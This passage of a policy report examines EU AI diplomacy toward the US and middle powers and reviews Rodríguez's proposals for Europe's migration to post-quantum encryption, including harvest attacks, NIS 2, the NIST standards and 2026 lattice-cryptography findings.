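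Trump's return also allows a better test of their three conditions. Washington still saw China as a threat, so the second condition held for the United States, but the EU and the United States no longer shared a vision. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes a federal government that now wants influence over the whole chain of AI technology, mainly to win a race with China. CERRE thinks this has brought American policy closer to the Chinese model. A common rival is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation when the partners want different things from the technology.

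The third condition also needs correcting. The authors thought it extremely difficult to adjust a law once it had been proposed, yet the EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia reported that negotiators needed a second attempt to agree, and doubted that the outcome had given companies lasting certainty. The amendment shows that "high risk" was less settled in 2023, and even in 2024, than the authors assumed. It does not prove that foreign pressure works, because late technical standards gave the EU its own reason for the delay.

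### Alliances or bargaining power

The EU has kept the idea of partnerships while relying less on Washington. In its International Digital Strategy of June 2025, it plans to deepen and connect its digital partnerships, including those with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada. This is similar to Rodríguez and Burwell's fifth recommendation, but they imagined the EU and the US leading such a group together.

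CERRE argues more fully for a similar approach. It classifies governments by how much control the state has over AI and how concentrated power is among private companies. The EU now combines strict regulation with a few very powerful firms. CERRE recommends moderate state control and more competition, in partnership with "middle powers" such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore. These countries also depend on foreign AI companies and prefer international agreements and non-binding rules. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project or gave input. Lighter regulation would suit them, but CERRE's call to enforce competition law would not.

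The middle powers share both values and an interest with Europe, which makes them more reliable partners on AI than the US was. But they have less to offer, because an agreement among countries that mostly buy their AI from American companies will not by itself give any of them chips or leading models. CERRE also points out that California, New York and other American states have passed AI laws in the spirit of Biden-era policy. The 2023 paper treated the United States as a single partner, but Europeans may now agree more with some state governments than with the federal government on rules for AI.

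Other critics doubt the whole approach of gathering like-minded countries. Cantero Gamito (2025) argues that the EU should build coalitions on shared strategic interests instead of "rhetorical alignment", and connect its rules to industrial capacity. Arnal and Jorge (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial (i)*, warn that deals among a few countries can fragment AI rules and harm trade, security and human rights. Rodríguez and Burwell partly anticipated this concern when they proposed taking the TTC's results to the UN and other broad forums. But if a small group writes the standards first, other countries can only accept or refuse them.

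*Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes that the EU identify what others cannot do without and use it as bargaining power to obtain computing power, access to advanced models or security benefits. The EU's main asset today is the Dutch company ASML, which controls 79% of the world market for lithography, the technology for printing the most advanced chips. ECFR thinks industrial data and manufacturing could become further assets. The EU could make access to them conditional on signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

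ECFR's best evidence comes from the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2025 the US restricted the number of AI chips that companies could export to 18 of the EU's 27 member states. The EU barely reacted, and Trump later withdrew the policy. The Biden administration had imposed the limits even though it had founded the TTC with the EU, signed the Joint AI Roadmap and spent nearly four years in talks with the EU about common values. According to ECFR, Trump has since threatened to put conditions on chip exports to make the EU weaken its digital rules.

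If the EU restricted ASML's exports to gain bargaining power, the Netherlands would bear much of the cost. ECFR concedes that the member states would first have to agree on when to use such restrictions. Europe is also the weaker party. The US has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while ECFR estimates that the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's data centres together would supply around 2% of the world's computing power. The US could respond to a threat to withhold ASML's machines by threatening to withhold chips.

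The two approaches solve different problems. Agreeing on terms and tests, as Rodríguez and Burwell wanted, can spare the maker of a CV tool from testing it twice, without threats from either side. It gave Europe no protection once an American government decided to limit Europe's supply of chips. For that protection, the EU needs to have something the US would not want to lose. This requires the capacity that Rodríguez had described as missing in 2021 and that the 2023 paper barely discusses.

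## Preparing European encryption for quantum computers

Rodríguez's most detailed account of what Europe needs to act independently concerns encryption. She raised the subject briefly in her 2021 essay for CIDOB. The EU had put an extra €1 billion into the Quantum Flagship, a research programme that began with a 2016 manifesto, but she expected China and the United States to lead in quantum technology. She also predicted that the encryption standards protecting European data for decades would come from NIST, the American standards agency.

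Rodríguez then wrote two papers for the EPC as part of a project supported by the Dutch programme Quantum Delta NL. In July 2023, Rodríguez (2023) set out how the EU should organise the move to new encryption in *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe*. In January 2025, Rodríguez (2025) turned to supply chains and money in *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe II*.

Rodríguez had moved to CEPS by the time of its follow-up task force, which started in April 2025. CEPS's web page for the task force, *Strengthening the EU transition to a Quantum Safe World*, lists her as one of three rapporteurs, who draft such a group's report. The task force has published two documents, CEPS's *Task Force comments to the NIS Cooperation Group* (2025) and a final report, *Strengthening the EU transition to a quantum-safe world* by Pupillo, Ashworth and colleagues (2025). Neither is evidence of her views,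 because the comments list no individual authors and the final report lists other rapporteurs but not her.

### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key opens it. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. A computer can split 3,233 into 61 times 53 almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer do the same for the 617-digit numbers in everyday use within a useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers in a useful time.

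Rodríguez lists the main public-key systems that such a machine would break. These systems protect bank and EU institution websites, financial transactions, electronic passports and Bitcoin. Encryption in which both sides already share the same secret key is much safer. The CEPS comments cite an estimate that breaking one such 128-bit key would take enough qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to cover the surface of the Moon.

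No quantum computer that can break current encryption is publicly known, but in a harvest attack, the attacker copies encrypted traffic now and stores it to decrypt once such a machine exists. Rodríguez points to Belgium, where a 2022 law sets declassification after 20, 30 or 50 years, depending on how secret a document is.

An example with numbers invented for this report shows the problem. Suppose that in 2026 a ministry has documents that must stay secret for 20 years, that it needs 10 years to replace its encryption, and that a quantum computer able to break its current encryption arrives in 2036. The secrecy and replacement periods add up to 30 years, but the computer is only 10 years away. A document sent in 2026 should stay secret until 2046, but an attacker who copied it can read it in 2036, ten years too soon. A document sent in 2036, just before the ministry finishes replacing its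 encryption, should stay secret until 2056 but is readable almost at once. A company whose data lose their value after a year is safe if it replaces its encryption by 2035.

New encryption cannot protect copies that an attacker has already taken. Rodríguez (2023) wrote in *A Quantum Cybersecurity Agenda for Europe*, her slides for a November 2023 conference, that it was too late to prevent harvest attacks and that Europe could only limit the damage. Governments can't choose when a rival builds a quantum computer that can break current encryption, and they can do little about how long a secret stays sensitive. But they can shorten the migration to new encryption, which is why she is so impatient about it.

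The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that researchers believe even a quantum computer can't solve. It runs on ordinary hardware, so Rodríguez thought switching would take "little more than a software update". That is roughly true for a web browser but much too optimistic for a whole economy. Pupillo and colleagues report that past changes of security standards took 10 to 15 years, and that a large bank could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on this change.

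### One European plan

In 2023 Rodríguez thought the EU was preparing for quantum computers on the wrong timescale. The United States had been developing post-quantum standards since 2016 and had told its federal agencies to list their vulnerable systems. The EU had concentrated on quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys as quantum signals that an eavesdropper can't read without disturbing them. All 27 member states had joined EuroQCI, a planned network of this kind for governments and critical infrastructure.

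Quantum key distribution needs special equipment and hardly works beyond 200 kilometres without relay stations, where an attacker could read the keys. It also can't confirm by itself who is at the other end. Rodríguez argued that EuroQCI drew attention away from harvest attacks, against which post-quantum cryptography could help much sooner. She made six recommendations:

1. The EU should adopt a coordinated action plan with goals and deadlines, and monitor national migration plans.
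2. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, should host a group of experts seconded from the member states.
3. The EU should help set priorities and promote cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly if someone finds a flaw in it.
4. The Commission, the member states and their cybersecurity agencies should agree on which technologies to use and where.
5. The EU should coordinate research on the gaps, such as the relays that long-distance quantum key distribution needs.
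6. It should consider sandboxes, or supervised trials, to speed up early uses of quantum technology.

She gives two main reasons why separate national plans would fail. First, European economies are so closely connected that an attack on one company or government spreads to others. A German ministry could replace all its encryption and still lose data through a supplier in a country with no plan. Second, small countries are the most likely to fall behind because their few specialists are already busy complying with current rules. Only a few governments had published any plan by 2023, and they disagreed about the technology. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands favoured combining the two methods, with post-quantum cryptography first, while France was reluctant to use quantum key distribution at all.

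This is a good argument for common deadlines and shared expertise, but a weaker one for agreeing on quantum key distribution, because a country that builds a network for it doesn't make its neighbours less safe.

### Supply chains, NIS 2 and money

The 2025 paper starts with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers compromised an American software company and sent its customers malicious code as a routine update. The campaign began in September 2019, and nobody responded until December 2020. Rodríguez concludes that a quantum-safe organisation is still exposed if its suppliers are not quantum-safe.

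The conclusion is sound, but her examples do little to show what a quantum computer would add. She suggests that attackers could guess passwords more successfully and mentions the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but those attackers used a password that had already leaked. Forged digital signatures are a more serious danger. Devices check an update's signature to confirm that it comes from its maker, so a machine that could forge signatures could make a malicious update look genuine.

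She relies mainly on NIS 2, a 2022 directive that sets cybersecurity duties for sectors the EU regards as critical and requires organisations to assess their suppliers' security. She wants the Commission to use the directive's list of sectors to decide who must migrate first, and to add quantum risks to the supplier assessments. Each member state would name an authority to oversee the work, as it already does under NIS 2. She writes that the directive doesn't explicitly cover encryption, but her own table lists encryption among its obligations, which makes her proposal easier to carry out than she suggests. She also proposes an EU-wide database of vulnerable infrastructure. It would help avoid duplicated work, but it would also be a very attractive target for attackers, and she doesn't discuss how to protect it.

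In the sequel, Rodríguez also calls for quantum-safe products in public procurement and in EU cybersecurity certification. To fund the transition, she suggests using InvestEU, which has a €26.2 billion budget guarantee, and the €1.6 billion cybersecurity part of the Digital Europe Programme. She adds that the spending could create European companies and reduce dependence on foreign quantum-safe products. But both funds have many other purposes, and she does not estimate how much Europe needs. The only migration cost she cites is $7.1 billion for US federal agencies alone.

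She is also more favourable to quantum key distribution than in 2023 and asks for one "dual" roadmap covering it and post-quantum cryptography. She reasons that nobody has proved post-quantum algorithms secure, while quantum key distribution also protects the physical connection. Her sponsor's interest matters more here because quantum networks need new quantum hardware and post-quantum cryptography does not. She does report that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden judged quantum key distribution unsuitable for most practical uses in January 2024, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) also prefers post-quantum cryptography. On that evidence, the EU should fund quantum key distribution as research and keep it out of the migration deadlines.

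### Her dates and the EU's

Rodríguez's estimates of when a quantum computer will break encryption are weaker than her case for preparing. In 2023 she put the chance at one in seven by 2026 and 50% by 2031, citing a 2016 study by the mathematician Michele Mosca. Four months later, she expressed "high confidence" in her slides that Europe would feel the effects during the 2024–2029 Commission term, although she had cited only a 50% chance by 2031. The 2025 paper gives 2030 as the estimated date in one place, without a source, and mentions 2027 in another, citing the same Mosca study.

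The absence of such a quantum computer so far is consistent with a one-in-seven chance, and 2030 is still possible. Pupillo and colleagues write that such computers could appear "as early as the next decade", which makes 2027 look much too early. But Rodríguez's policy doesn't depend on the exact year, since the ministry in the example would already be late even if the machine arrived in 2036.

The EU has since taken up several of her ideas, but there is no evidence that her papers were the reason. In April 2024 the Commission recommended a coordinated roadmap and a sub-group of national experts. She had proposed placing the group under ENISA, but it belongs to the NIS Cooperation Group, where member states coordinate on cybersecurity. According to the European Commission, all member states should start the transition by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, under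 the roadmap that followed in June 2025. Heise's *Cryptocalypse* gives energy and telecommunications as examples of infrastructure that has to meet the 2030 date. The deadline for medium-risk uses is 2035.

Rodríguez wanted every operator of essential services and every public administration to certify by the end of 2027 that its sensitive information had post-quantum protection. The EU's date is three years later, which is more realistic given how long it takes to migrate to new encryption.

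The roadmap comes closest to her first recommendation, but it lacks the enforcement a European plan would need. CEPS objected that it leaves the initiative entirely to member states and sets no consequences for missed deadlines. In its final report in December 2025, the task force still found no unified European framework comparable to the American one.

France has meanwhile moved ahead on its own. Ivezic (2026) reported in *ANSSI Sets 2027 Deadline for Quantum-Safe Certification* that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, will stop certifying products that lack post-quantum cryptography in 2027. By 2030, it expects companies to buy only quantum-safe products. Rodríguez had asked for similar certification and procurement rules across the EU.

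### Relying on NIST's standards

Her forecast about NIST came true in August 2024, when NIST (2024) released its first three final standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. The forecast was fairly safe, since NIST had been at work for five years when she made it and Europe had no rival process. Europe had supplied much of the science but left the decisions to the US government. Of the 19 researchers behind the four algorithms that NIST selected in 2022, Rodríguez counted 13 at European institutions.

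One objection to her sovereignty argument is that encryption works best when everyone uses the same standards. CEPS supports the NIST standards because they came from an open competition among the world's leading specialists, and because European companies that trade internationally need the same algorithms as their partners. Fewer researchers would probably look for flaws in separate European standards, and many companies would have to maintain two systems.

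Neither EPC paper answers this directly, but Rodríguez never asks for separate European algorithms. In 2023 she expected Europe to follow NIST and complained that the EU had lost the chance to lead. By her own idea of strategic autonomy, relying on NIST is a mild dependency. The standards are public, so Europe could keep using them if relations with Washington broke down, which is not true of an American cloud service. Europe has less influence over what NIST standardises next.

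On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards depends on problems about lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes the encryption efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that a new quantum algorithm exploits this structure. As one measure of the lattice's size grows, the work needed for an attack rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

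The two standards keep that measure fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so the discovery doesn't make them easy to break. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even their smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical. The group expects the new attack to improve, but it advises organisations to continue migrating because a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far fewer resources. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

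Discoveries by AI companies add to the urgency. American security agencies announced on 2 December that the companies had disclosed findings affecting some encryption now in use, though the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, stresses that these unpublished findings are separate from the lattice results. He also reports that NIST will soon set earlier dates for retiring the older encryption.

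European authorities have not agreed whether to change their own deadlines. ANSSI sees no immediate operational threat and is keeping its 2030 target for sensitive systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA et cryptographie* (2026). German authorities do not rule out shorter deadlines, and the Commission wants to speed up its planned Quantum Act, according to Claessens's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026).

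The lattice results strengthen Rodríguez's case for cryptographic agility more than her case for European leadership. She warned in 2023 that nobody could test post-quantum algorithms against a real quantum computer, and that researchers had already found flaws in some of NIST's candidates. If almost everyone uses lattice-based encryption, one newly discovered weakness could endanger them all, whichever country wrote the standard.

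The EU roadmap recommends hybrids, which combine a post-quantum algorithm with an older one, while the NSA recommends post-quantum algorithms alone. A hybrid helps if an ordinary computer can break the new algorithm. It would not help against a practical version of the new lattice attack, because a quantum computer could break the older algorithm too. Europe would need a second post-quantum method, built on different mathematics, to protect against that attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more methods of this kind, even if they are less efficient. European governments could fund that work and submit the results to the same international process, without creating a separate European standard.
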